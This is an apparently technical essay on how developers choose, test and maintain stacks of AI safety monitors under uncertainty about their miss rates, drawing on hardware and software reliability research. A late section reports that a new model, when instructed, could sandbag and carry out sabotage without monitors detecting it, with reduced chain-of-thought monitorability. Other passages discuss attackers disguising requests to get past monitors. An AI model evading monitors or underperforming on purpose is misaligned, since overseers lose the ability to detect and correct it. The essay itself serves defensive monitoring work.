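A developer could instead compare stacks by a miss rate that each will probably not exceed, such as the 90th percentile, which a stack has a 90% chance of staying at or below. *Genetic algorithm to maximize a lower-bound for system time-to-failure* (2002) applies the same idea to hardware, searching for the design that maximizes a low percentile of time to failure, a time the system will probably outlast.

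The choice of percentile matters a lot when there are only two possibilities. Any percentile below the 70th selects N+N, and any above it selects J+J. No percentile selects N+J, even though that pair has the lowest average.

A percentile also ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. A third type of monitor might have a 96% chance of a 2% miss rate and a 4% chance of a 50% miss rate. At the 95th percentile, two of these monitors have a joint miss rate of only 0.04%, far below that of J+J, but their average joint miss rate is about 1.04%, almost three times that of J+J.

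#### Coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. *Review and comparison of system reliability optimization algorithms considering reliability estimation uncertainty* (Coit, Jin and Tekiner, 2009) compares this measure with percentiles and with the mean and variance. One method finds the design with the smallest coefficient of variation among those that meet a minimum reliability.

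The choice then depends heavily on the minimum. If the developer accepts any pair with an average miss rate below 1%, all three qualify and J+J ranks first because it has no uncertainty. If the limit is 0.33%, only N+J qualifies. The developer should also calculate the coefficient from reliability, not from the miss rate. Otherwise, a stack that misses 0.01% with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points would look ten times as uncertain as one that misses 10% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

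*System reliability optimization considering uncertainty* (2011) gives two algorithms for this problem. One is guaranteed to find the best design, but it allows only one type of component in each subsystem. The other allows mixed types and searches for a good design. The first would exclude N+J because it mixes two types, and N+J is the only pair that hedges the uncertainty about N.

### Rules that use only ranges

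A developer who can't justify a specific probability, such as 70%, may still be willing to say that N's miss rate is between 2% and 12%. *The robust deviation redundancy allocation problem with interval component reliabilities* (Feizollahi and Modarres, 2012) applies minimax regret to hardware when engineers know only upper and lower bounds on each component's reliability.

The largest regrets are 1.08 points for N+N, 0.36 for N+J and 0.32 for J+J, so J+J is narrowly the best choice by this measure. If the upper bound for N were 11% instead of 12%, the largest regret for N+J would fall to 0.30 points and N+J would be the best choice. This sensitivity to the upper bound is a serious weakness because someone has to choose the bound, often with little evidence.

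Removing an option that the rule would not have selected can also change the selection. With the upper bound at 11%, suppose only one N monitor is available, so N+N is impossible. The regret for J+J then falls from 0.32 points to 0.24, because the best alternative when N is good is now N+J. The rule therefore selects J+J instead of N+J, although neither pair has changed.

Calculating regret is harder for redundant systems than for many other problems. When total cost is a sum, the largest regret always occurs with each cost at one end of its range. Joint miss rates are products, so checking only the ends of the ranges may not find the largest regret. For example, N+J does worst relative to N+N when N misses 3%, which is between the ends of its range. Feizollahi and Modarres developed four exact methods for this problem, and *Redundancy allocation with non-identical component and uncertainty*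 applies minimax regret to systems that mix component types.

Even for simple sums, the problem can be hard to solve when there are many candidate layers. *Linear Objective Problems* (2026) describes it as a game in which one player chooses a design and an adversary responds with the most damaging values in the ranges. The yes-or-no version belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe includes harder problems than ordinary redundancy allocation. A computer can still check every stack when there are only ten candidate layers.

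#### Limiting how many layers are at their worst

Assuming that every layer is at its worst can be too pessimistic. *The robust redundancy allocation problem in series-parallel systems with budgeted uncertainty* (Feizollahi, Ahmed and Modarres, 2014) uses a budget to limit how far the components' reliabilities can collectively depart from their estimates. In a simple version, the developer assumes that no more than a certain number of layers are at their worst at once.

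Three new monitors of different types might each have an estimated miss rate of 5% and a worst case of 12%. Assuming they miss independently, if all three are at their worst, all three miss the same problem 0.17% of the time. If only one can be at its worst and the other two miss at the estimated 5%, this falls to 0.03%.

The budget should count types of monitor rather than individual monitors. If N is poor, both monitors in N+N are poor, so a budget of one monitor would hide the risk that makes this pair a bad choice. The developer must also choose the budget's size, which requires judging how likely several types are to perform worse than expected at the same time.

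#### Converting ranges into single scores

Ranges are hard to compare when one lies inside another. J's 6% lies within N's range of 2% to 12%, so neither monitor is clearly better. Xu, Pi and colleagues (2022), in *An Angle-Based Bi-Objective Optimization Algorithm for Redundancy Allocation*, note that an earlier search method didn't compare nested ranges.

Other methods convert each range to a single value, and the result depends on the conversion. The midpoint of N's range is 7%, so comparing midpoints favours J, but using N's average of 5% favours N. Xu and colleagues search with the ranges themselves instead of converting them first. In two experiments, their algorithm ran faster and found a wider spread of designs than the alternatives. These results don't show whether the chosen designs would perform better in use, and the method still assumes that components fail independently.

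A similar approach treats the best and worst cases as two separate objectives. *On the optimal redundancy allocation for multi-state series–parallel systems under epistemic uncertainty* does this for the share of time that a system is working, and reports better and faster results than a standard genetic algorithm. The approach wouldn't help much in choosing among the three pairs. N+N does best if N is good, J+J does best if N is poor, and N+J is in between in both cases. No pair beats another in both cases, so all three remain options.

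#### Guarding against the wrong probabilities

Distributionally robust methods require more information than a range but less than a full set of probabilities. The developer supplies a few facts about the uncertain quantity, such as its average, spread and range, and plans for the worst set of probabilities that fits them. *Distributionally Robust Design for Redundancy Allocation* uses this approach to find the cheapest system whose reliability stays above a threshold when engineers don't know exactly how the components' lifetimes vary. Its model can include common-cause failures, and computational tests supported its ability to protect reliability.

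Suppose the developer knows only that N's miss rate averages 5% and lies between 2% and 12%. The average joint miss rate of N+N is then at most 0.46%, which it reaches when N's miss rate has a 70% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 12%, as in the example. For N+J, the average joint miss rate is 0.30% whatever the probabilities are, because it depends on N's miss rate only through its average.

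The limit depends on the range of miss rates N could have. If N could miss anything from 0% to 100%, the limit for N+N would be 5%, because an average of 5% is compatible with a 5% chance that N misses everything, and a second N might add nothing. The method also assumes the average is known, but the average may be as hard to estimate as the probabilities.

*Redundancy allocation under state‐dependent distributional uncertainty of component lifetimes* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) allows the average, spread and range of a component's lifetime to depend on the state the component is in. A developer could adapt this by describing a monitor's miss rate separately for ordinary misuse and for organised attacks, instead of using one wide range for both.

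#### Fuzzy numbers

Fuzzy numbers can represent vague judgements, such as an engineer's opinion that N misses "about 5%". They give each possible rate a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the description. In a type-2 fuzzy number, the score can be a range, to allow for disagreement between experts. *Type-2 fuzzy reliability redundancy allocation problem and its solution* builds these numbers from several experts' opinions about reliability and cost. It found that particle swarm optimisation, which moves many trial designs towards the best ones found so far, worked better than a genetic algorithm for finding good designs.

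Fuzzy numbers are harder to use when the method has to select a design. *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* first reduces each fuzzy reliability to a single value, then applies five optimisation methods to a pharmaceutical plant. If a developer replaced N's uncertain miss rate with a single value of 5%, N+N would again appear to miss 0.25%, because the single value leaves out the variance that should have ruled that pair out. Fuzzy numbers are more useful for recording disagreement than for choosing between stacks, unless the calculation tracks which monitors share an unknown rate.

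### Regret when conditions change

A miss rate can also be uncertain because nobody knows what traffic the monitor will receive. *System redundancy optimization with uncertain stress-based component reliability* (Chatwattanasiri, Coit and Wattanapongsakorn, 2016) studies hardware that may face different stresses in future. It defines regret across the possible future conditions and looks for the design whose largest regret is smallest.

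For a monitor, a change in traffic is the equivalent of a change in stress. Suppose further tests show that N misses 2% of plainly worded requests and 12% of disguised ones, while J misses 6% of both. N is better when fewer than 40% of harmful requests are disguised. If the developer expects the share to be between 10% and 60%, N's largest regret is 2 percentage points and J's is 3, so N is now the minimax-regret choice.

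The choice changed because the developer ruled out traffic made up entirely of disguised requests. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary misuse, but attackers who know about N's weakness could disguise every request, which would return N's largest regret to 6 points.

### When nobody has measured the overlap

So far, the example has assumed that monitors miss independently once their miss rates are fixed. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a model from uncertainty about the model itself and about what it leaves out. N's miss rate is a number in the model, but independence is part of the model itself, so measuring each monitor's miss rate more precisely won't show whether the independence assumption is right.

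Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with earthquakes. According to research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a study's conclusions can depend on whether similar equipment in the same place fails independently. The research also reports that experts had long believed the usual method needed improvement but had not agreed on how to improve it.

Even without measuring the overlap, the developer knows that a pair can't miss more cases than its better monitor misses alone. The next table compares the pairs in this worst case, where the weaker monitor also misses every case the better one misses.

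| Pair | Average if independent | Average at the limit | At the limit if N is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+N | 0.46% | 5.0% | 12% |
| N+J | 0.30% | 3.2% | 6% |
| J+J | 0.36% | 6.0% | 6% |

If misses are independent, a cautious developer would choose J+J, because its worst-case miss rate is 0.36%, against 0.72% for N+J. At the limit, where misses overlap as much as possible, both pairs miss 6% if N is poor, but N+J misses only 2% if N is good. These limits therefore give a developer who knows nothing about the overlap no reason to prefer J+J.

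The limit can also make one good monitor a better choice than two weaker ones. Suppose a single monitor misses 1% and costs the same as two that each miss 5%. Together, the two weaker monitors miss 0.25% if their misses are independent and 5% if their misses overlap completely. They beat the single monitor only if φ is below about 0.16. In Yang's test, two judge models had a φ of about 0.43, at which the two weaker monitors would together miss 2.3%. A developer who plans to use two similar judges should therefore choose the single monitor unless a test shows much less overlap than Yang found.

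Assuming complete overlap is usually too pessimistic. Yang's two judges together missed only about half as many harmful actions as this limit allows, and the rule layer and a judge together missed far fewer. The limit is most useful for checking whether a decision depends on the overlap. If the same stack ranks higher under both complete overlap and independence, the developer has less need to know the exact overlap; otherwise they need at least a rough measurement of it.

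Even a small test of two monitors together can tighten the limit on their joint miss rate. If N and J never miss the same case in a test of 300 harmful cases, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 1%, far below J's own 6%. With three or more layers, the joint miss rate can't exceed that of any pair among them, so a low measured rate for one pair also limits the rate for the stack.

### Why the best result is usually too good

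Comparing many stacks creates another error, because the stack that tests best tends to look better than it is, even if every measurement is unbiased. Suppose ten stacks all truly miss 5% of harmful cases, and the developer tests each on 300 cases. Each should miss about 15, but some will miss fewer by chance. If the results are independent, the best-looking stack will miss about 9.5 on average, for a measured rate of 3.2%. With 1,000 stacks, the best would miss only about 4.4 on average, or 1.5%, which is less than a third of its true rate.

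Real stacks share layers and test cases, so their results tend to rise and fall together and the error is usually smaller. Some error remains because the search still favours layers that happened to do well on those cases.

Luck can lower a layer's measured miss rate most when the test is short. Suppose N and J both have a true miss rate of 6%, and the developer knows J's rate but tests N on only 50 cases. There is about a 42% chance that N will look better than J. When it does, its measured miss rate will average 2.9%, less than half the true rate. A new monitor that has just won a comparison may therefore deserve more doubt than one that wasn't selected on its test results.

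The usual remedy is to test the chosen stack on cases held out of the search. With 600 cases, the developer could choose a stack using 300 and measure its miss rate on the other 300. If every candidate had a true miss rate of 5%, the chosen one would miss 15 of the held-out cases on average, however few it had missed in the search.

This works only if the developer doesn't use the held-out results to choose again. If three finalists all truly miss 5% and the developer picks whichever does best on the held-out cases, the winner's measured miss rate will average about 4.0%. The developer can use the held-out results to choose between finalists, but then needs fresh cases to estimate the winner's miss rate. Thresholds and combination weights should also be final before the held-out test begins.

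Variations of one attack need to stay together, either in the set used to select the stack or in the held-out test set. If a developer has 30 wordings of a request and puts half in each set, a stack selected for catching the first 15 will probably catch the others too. The test would be a poor measure of how the stack handles a new attack.

Harmful cases that the model would answer are often scarce, so setting half of them aside may leave too few for choosing a stack. Cross-validation uses the cases more efficiently. The developer divides them into five groups, searches for the best stack using four groups, counts its misses in the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test. The five searches may select different stacks, so the combined miss rate measures how well the selection procedure works rather than how well the deployed stack works. If the five stacks have little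 in common, this suggests that the data can't identify a single best one.

### Averages, worst cases and people who adapt

If every leak does about the same harm, the developer should minimise the average number of leaks. In the earlier service with 100 harmful requests a month, N+J would leak 0.30 a month on average and J+J would leak 0.36. Choosing J+J to avoid uncertainty would mean accepting more expected leaks, so the developer should have a reason for it.

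A fixed target can be such a reason. If the target is a miss rate of at most 1%, N+J is acceptable whether N is good or poor, because its miss rate is at most 0.72%. N+N has a 30% chance of exceeding the target. If the target were 0.5%, only J+J would be certain to meet it, and the developer might reasonably prefer J+J to N+J. Removing the stacks that could plausibly exceed the target, then choosing the one with the lowest average miss rate from the rest, avoids most of the problems with pure worst-case rules.

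Developers can choose more cautiously without considering only the worst case. Rockafellar and Royset's *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness* puts expected values, utility functions and limits on failure probability in a single framework. One intermediate rule averages only the worst part of the possible outcomes. Over the worst 50%, N+J misses 0.48% and J+J misses 0.36%, so J+J is better. The two pairs tie at the worst 75%, and N+J is better above that. This rule makes the degree of caution explicit, but it still needs probabilities.

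Attackers who adapt to the stack can weaken the case for averaging, depending on why the miss rate is uncertain. If N misses 2% of every kind of harmful request, attackers can't make it miss 12% just by learning about it. The developer's 70% and 30% then describe uncertainty about a fixed miss rate, and averaging over them is reasonable. But if N misses 2% of some kinds and 12% of others, attackers can send only the second kind, and 12% becomes a better forecast than the 5% average.

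Worst-case rules have a weakness here too, because they account only for the possibilities the developer has listed. J looks safe because its miss rate is well measured, but those measurements come from past cases, and attackers may have had more time to study an established monitor. If an attack could raise J's miss rate to 20%, a worst-case rule would favour N, whose worst-case miss rate is 12%. The developer therefore has to give J's miss rate a range as well, and J's long record may do little to narrow it.

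For determined attackers, it may be more useful to consider what happens if someone finds a reliable way past one type of monitor. In N+N or J+J, the same method could defeat both monitors and let everything through. In N+J, an attacker who defeats N still faces J, which misses 6%, and one who defeats J still faces N, which misses at most 12%. This is a strong argument for mixing types, and it doesn't depend on the 70% and 30%.

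The argument fails if one method defeats both types of monitor. Softer wording had something like this effect in Karne's test, where all seven monitors caught a smaller share of the requests that the model answered. A developer can check for this by running the inputs that get past N through J, and those that get past J through N. If most of the inputs that defeat one monitor also defeat the other, N+J offers much less protection against attackers than its average miss rate suggests.

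## Deciding whether to test more or add a layer

Further testing could show whether N misses 2% or 12% of harmful cases. The test has value only if the result might change which monitor the developer chooses, and the developer can calculate beforehand the most it could save.

### The most that a test could save

The expected value of perfect information is the expected loss of the best choice now, minus the expected loss if the developer could learn the true rates first. Here the loss is the number of misses per 100 harmful requests. If the developer can run only one monitor, N is the best choice now, with an average of 5 misses. A developer who knew N's true rate would keep N if it missed 2% and switch to J, which misses 6%, if N missed 12%:

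5 − (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6) = 1.8

No test of N, however large, can save more than this on average. For the service with 100 harmful requests a month, a test can prevent at most 1.8 leaks a month on average.

Uncertainty about a rate doesn't by itself make a test worthwhile. Suppose J's miss rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. N's average is below that whole range, so the developer would choose N whatever the result of testing J, and a test of J alone would be worth nothing.

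Adding J to N may be worth more than any test of N. If the two monitors miss independently, the pair misses 0.3 per 100, a reduction of 4.7. Even if their misses overlap completely, the pair misses 3.2 on average, the same as a developer running one monitor with perfect information about which is better. But the pair raises more false alarms, and making the thresholds stricter to reduce them could cancel the advantage. The developer also has to pay for J every month, but for the test only once.

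A developer who can run two monitors gains much less from testing N. N+J is the best pair now, at 0.30 misses per 100. Knowing N's rate would let the developer choose N+N if N is good and J+J if it is poor, which would lower the average to 0.14. The test could therefore prevent at most 0.16 misses per 100, or about one leak every six months.

### What a test of limited size is worth

A real test can mislead, so the developer should switch from N to J only if the result raises the chance that N is poor from 30% to more than 40%. At 40%, the two have the same average miss rate. In a test of 50 harmful cases, the developer should keep N after three misses, which would raise the chance to 37%, and switch after four, which would raise it to 80%.

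| Harmful cases tested | Switch to J if N misses | Chance of rejecting a good N | Chance of keeping a poor N | Misses saved per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 or more | 18% | 28% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 2 or more | 6% | 29% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 4 or more | 2% | 13% | 1.51 |
| 100 | 6 or more | 2% | 2% | 1.73 |

The first ten test cases provide almost half of the possible reduction in misses, although their results mislead the developer about a fifth of the time. Going from 50 cases to 100 prevents only another 0.22 misses per 100. Choosing between two monitors can therefore take far fewer cases than showing that a miss rate is below 1%, which takes 299 cases without a miss.

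Small tests work well here because N's two possible rates, 2% and 12%, are far apart. If they were 5% and 7%, telling them apart would take many more cases, and a wrong choice would add only one miss per 100.

Even 50 cases may be expensive. At the rate at which Gemma answered Karne's original wordings, finding them would take about 540 harmful requests.

### Which tests to buy

The overlap between two layers is often more worth testing than either layer's own miss rate. In the earlier example, one monitor that misses 1% costs the same as two that each miss 5%. Suppose the developer sees an even chance that the two weaker monitors miss independently, for a joint miss rate of 0.25%, or overlap as much as Yang's judges did, for a joint rate of 2.3%. The pair's expected miss rate is then about 1.3%, so without more information the single monitor is the better choice. Knowing the overlap would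 lower the expected miss rate by almost 0.4 percentage points, because the developer could choose the pair if its misses were independent.

Running both weaker monitors on the same 300 harmful cases would probably settle the question. The developer should choose the pair if both monitors miss the same case in no more than two of the 300. This test has about a 4% chance of rejecting an independent pair and a 3% chance of accepting an overlapping one.

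Existing test results may already put an upper limit on the joint miss rate. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a limit that engineers can calculate separately for each kind of case. Suppose half of the harmful requests are plainly worded and half are disguised. One monitor misses 2% of the plain requests and 12% of the disguised ones, while another misses 10% and 2%. Their overall miss rates are 7% and 6%, but the pair misses a request only when both monitors do, so it can't miss more than 2% of either kind, or more than 2% overall.

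When layers change what other layers receive, as some of Alotaibi and Ahmed's did, the developer needs to test the assembled stack. Researchers at City St George's, a university in London, describe the direct way to assess a redundant system as observing all of it in operational testing. High scores for one layer are a poor substitute for testing the whole stack. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports tests in which attackers tried to get past the model's refusals with the production safeguards removed, and acknowledges that these tests measure only one layer.

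#### Looking for leaks in different ways

Repeating one method of attack brings diminishing returns. Suppose automated attackers find 80% of one kind of weakness and 10% of another, and the stack has equal numbers of each. One round finds 45% of all the weaknesses, and a second raises the total only to 57.5%. A team of people might find 10% of the first kind and 60% of the second, or 35% overall. Using the team instead of a second automated round would raise the total to 73%, even though the team alone finds fewer weaknesses than one automated round.

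The example follows a result by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They found that the value of combining test methods depends on how good each method is and how often the methods find the same faults. They estimated both in an experiment on railway signalling.

#### Counting the leaks that a layer newly catches

A developer choosing the next layer for an any-flag stack can run each candidate on the harmful cases that the current stack misses. The cases a candidate flags are the leaks it would prevent if the thresholds stayed the same. If the stack misses 30 of 3,000 harmful cases, each candidate needs to be run on only those 30, plus enough harmless cases to count the false alarms it would add. If a candidate catches 15 of the 30, the 95% exact interval for the share of leaks it would stop is 31% to 69%. Thirty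 cases are therefore enough to identify a useless candidate but too few to rank two similar ones.

The developer can measure an existing layer's contribution by removing its verdicts from the table and counting the additional misses. In Yang's test, the rules and all four judges together missed 2 of 560 harmful actions. Without the rules, the judges would have missed 19, so the rules contributed 17 catches. Removing any one judge would have added 0 to 2 misses.

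Adding these contributions together doesn't give the effect of removing several layers at once. The four judges' separate contributions total only 4, but removing all four would raise the misses from 2 to 78, because another judge would catch most of what each one catches. The developer should remove one layer at a time and recount after each removal.

### Using test results to repair layers

Developers also use the leaks they find to retrain their monitors, which can make the monitors more alike. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, modelled two separately written versions of a program that developers improve through testing. If both versions come from the same development method, testing them on the same cases makes them fail together more often, on average, than testing each on its own set of cases of the same size.

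Suppose two monitors both miss a certain attack until they are retrained on it, and each of two test sets independently has a 50% chance of containing it. If each monitor is retrained on a different set, there is a 25% chance that both still miss the attack. If both are retrained on the same set, the chance is 50%. If both are retrained on both sets, the chance is again 25%, but each monitor's own chance of missing the attack is also 25%, down from 50% with one set.

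Popov and Littlewood therefore see a reason to share test cases when they are expensive to create but cheap to run, as is usually true of the harmful examples used to test monitors. Separate sets make more sense when running the tests is the main expense.

Reviewing only the cases on which two monitors disagree takes less work, but it does little to reduce leaks from an any-flag stack. The stack already catches every harmful case on which the monitors disagree, and a case that both miss never reaches the reviewer. Popov and Littlewood found that, in the worst case, this kind of testing improves each software version but leaves the pair no more reliable. Retraining monitors on the cases where they disagree reduces leaks only if it also helps them catch cases that both miss.

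### Another version or more verification

The developer could spend the money on improving an existing layer instead of adding a new one. Software engineers have a similar choice between writing several versions of a program and verifying one version more thoroughly. Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions of ordinary quality were likely to be better value than one excellent version.

Popov, Strigini and Littlewood examined the choice in 2000 with a model in which a better development process lowers the probability that each possible fault remains in the finished program. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, set out a model of this kind in detail. Each possible fault i has a probability pᵢ of being in a version, and it makes that version fail on a share qᵢ of cases. If faults occur independently and affect different cases, the averages are:

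one version's failure rate = sum of pᵢ × qᵢ

two versions' joint failure rate = sum of pᵢ² × qᵢ

A monitor's fault could be a type of attack that it always misses. Suppose type A makes up 2% of harmful cases and each monitor has a 50% chance of missing it, while type B makes up 10% and each monitor has a 10% chance of missing it. On average, one monitor misses 2% of harmful cases, and 0.6% get past both of two separately developed monitors. If testing and repair halved a single monitor's chances of missing A and B, it would still miss 1% on average. Cutting those chances to a fifth would reduce its average to 0.4%, which is better than the pair.

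Improving the monitors also changes how much a second one helps. At first, a single monitor misses about 3.3 times as often as the pair. Halving both monitors' chance of missing either type A or type B reduces a single monitor's average miss rate to 1.5%. But the change for type A raises the ratio to 6.7, while the change for type B lowers it to 2.9.

According to Littlewood and colleagues' summary of the 2000 study, a better development process doesn't necessarily favour redundant versions. Whether it does depends on the probabilities of particular faults, which developers rarely know.

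The experimental evidence is also mixed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, removed the least reliable programs from Knight and Leveson's data to imitate a better development process. Groups of three failed 7 times less often than single programs with the four worst programs removed, and 92 times less often with the 15 worst removed. In data from the NASA project, by contrast, the gain fell from about 64-fold in conditions where single programs failed on 0.64% of cases to only about twofold where they failed on 0.004%.

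Popov and Strigini also derived an upper limit that a developer could use with rough estimates. On average, the pair's joint failure rate is no higher than one version's failure rate multiplied by the largest pᵢ, which is 2% × 0.5 = 1% in the example. They acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false but expect the main results to hold. The limit is unsafe for monitors trained on the same data, because a gap in the data could make both miss the same attack.

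A measured gain from redundancy may not carry over to improved versions. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) used pairs of programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, with one program from each university. The pairs failed about 64 times less often than single programs but 30 times more often than they would have if the programs had failed independently. If every program became 100 times more reliable, a pair would fail about once in 10 million cases if the first ratio stayed the same, or about once in a billion if the second did. No theory justifies choosing either ratio, so a developer who retrains two monitors should measure again how often they fail together.

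#### Verifying a simple layer

Redundancy and verification can also work together. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a computerised protection system and a simpler, hard-wired one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a simple enough second system might contain no design faults at all. If the first system fails 1 time in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the second is flawed, the chance of both failing because of design faults is 1 in 10 million. This calculation assumes only that the second system's chance of being flawed is unrelated to how often the first fails. It doesn't require the two systems to fail independently on each case.

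For an AI agent, the second system could be a rule that denies it all network access. If the monitors miss 1% of attempts to send data out and the rule has a 1% chance of being flawed, the expected leak rate is at most 0.01%. The argument applies only to harms that a simple rule can block completely, so it wouldn't help a developer who has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is dangerous.

### Choosing layers and upkeep together

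Upkeep can matter as much as the number of layers, because new attacks make old monitors less effective. *A Bi-Objective MDP Design approach to redundancy allocation with dynamic maintenance* (Fairley, Shone and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to decide together how many components of each type to install and which failed ones to repair in each situation. With three components installed, for example, it may be better to wait until a second one fails before starting repairs.

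Letting the repair policy vary in this way gave better Pareto fronts with more designs on them, and some designs were better on both objectives than any found without this variation. In 2 of 42 cases, Fairley and colleagues' fast search method missed a design that the exact method found.

Unlike these components, monitors can get worse without visibly failing, so the developer has to test them before deciding on repairs. Suppose monitors miss harmful cases independently of each other, and each one misses 5% of them in the first month after retraining, 15% in the second and 25% in the third.

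| Monitors and retraining | Retraining jobs per quarter | Average joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two, both in the same month each quarter | 2 | 2.9% |
| Two, in different months of each quarter | 2 | 1.9% |
| Three, all in the same month each quarter | 3 | 0.64% |
| Two, both every month | 6 | 0.25% |

Staggering the retraining reduces misses by a third with no extra work. Retraining two monitors every month works better than adding a third monitor and retraining all three once a quarter, but it takes six retraining jobs a quarter instead of three. It costs less only if the three extra jobs cost less than running another monitor.

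### Measuring again after deployment

A developer can measure a deployed stack by inserting known harmful cases into live traffic. Because they pass through the real system, these cases can also reveal a filter that has stopped working or a judge that keeps timing out. Suppose the developer inserts ten a day, or 300 a month, and investigates if the stack misses eight or more in a month. A stack that still misses 1% has about a 1% chance of triggering an investigation each month, while one whose miss rate has risen to 5% has about a 98% chance.

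Staff need to give seeded cases a hidden mark so that a miss causes no harm, and keep these cases out of the monitors' training data. The method measures misses only on attacks the developer already knows about.

Random audits of unflagged traffic can find new attacks, but even more slowly for a whole stack than for the single probe in the earlier example. If one leak a month gets past the stack, a 5% sample would contain a leak about once every 20 months, and staff would have to review about 500,000 requests a month. If half the leaks are among the 10,000 unflagged requests with the highest suspicion scores each month, reviewing those would find a leak about every two months. The developer should still review some random requests, since reviewing only the highest-scoring ones would miss an attack that gets low scores from every monitor.

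Some events call for a new test right away:

- **A new model version.** This includes the judges, since a provider can substitute another version without notice, as happened in Yang's study.
- **Changed traffic.** A new product, language or group of users can bring cases that the old test set lacked.
- **A revised policy.** If the definition of harm changes, someone has to relabel the old test cases before using them again.

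In the Astra system card, OpenAI cautions against directly comparing most scores with those in earlier cards because policies, graders and datasets change. A developer can avoid this problem by running the old and new versions of a system on the same current test. OpenAI also retired two tests of prompt injection, in which outside content gives a model malicious instructions, because recent models already scored close to the maximum. A test that every candidate passes can't help a developer choose between them, but it can still show when an old weakness has returned.

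### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

A new model can reduce the value of a layer even if the developer hasn't changed that layer. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, is less useful to monitors than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

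When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, in both cases without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

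These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra leaks more harm in normal use. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However, if the monitor reads a model's reasoning, a model that reveals less there may receive fewer flags even if it misbehaves as often.

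Better behaviour doesn't always make up for a weaker monitor. Suppose an old model attempts 100 harmful actions and a monitor that reads its chain of thought misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. If a new model attempts only 50 but the monitor's miss rate rises to 30%, 15 get through. A layer that checks the actions themselves might work as well as before. OpenAI similarly concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

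A layer can also lose value when the model improves. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% as the model improved. A monitor that caught half of the successful attacks would have prevented about 19 of every 1,000 attempted attacks before the improvement and about 1 after it, for the same price.

### When to change the stack or remove a layer

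The clearest reason to change a stack is that it leaks more than the target allows in seeded tests or audits. If most of the leaks have the same cause, such as a disguise that every judge misses, the developer should look for a layer that works differently before adding another judge. If the leaks have little in common, retraining or looser thresholds may help more.

A layer is a candidate for removal if it catches almost nothing that the others miss, raises many false alarms or causes faults in the rest of the stack. Removing it frees part of the false-alarm budget for the remaining layers, which can reduce misses. In Karne's test, the best monitor alone did better than all seven together.

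A layer that catches nothing new in a test of 300 harmful cases could still be the only one to catch up to 1% of harmful requests. For the service with 100 harmful requests a month, removing that layer could mean one more leak a month, which is as many as the target allows in total. A keyword filter that costs almost nothing and rarely raises false alarms is probably worth keeping for that possible benefit, but a judge that costs $20,000 a month may not be.

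Before removing a layer, the developer can let it keep checking traffic for a few months without acting on its flags. Staff should promptly review any case that only this layer flags, because the other layers have let it through. If the layer finds real leaks, the developer can switch it back on without rebuilding it.
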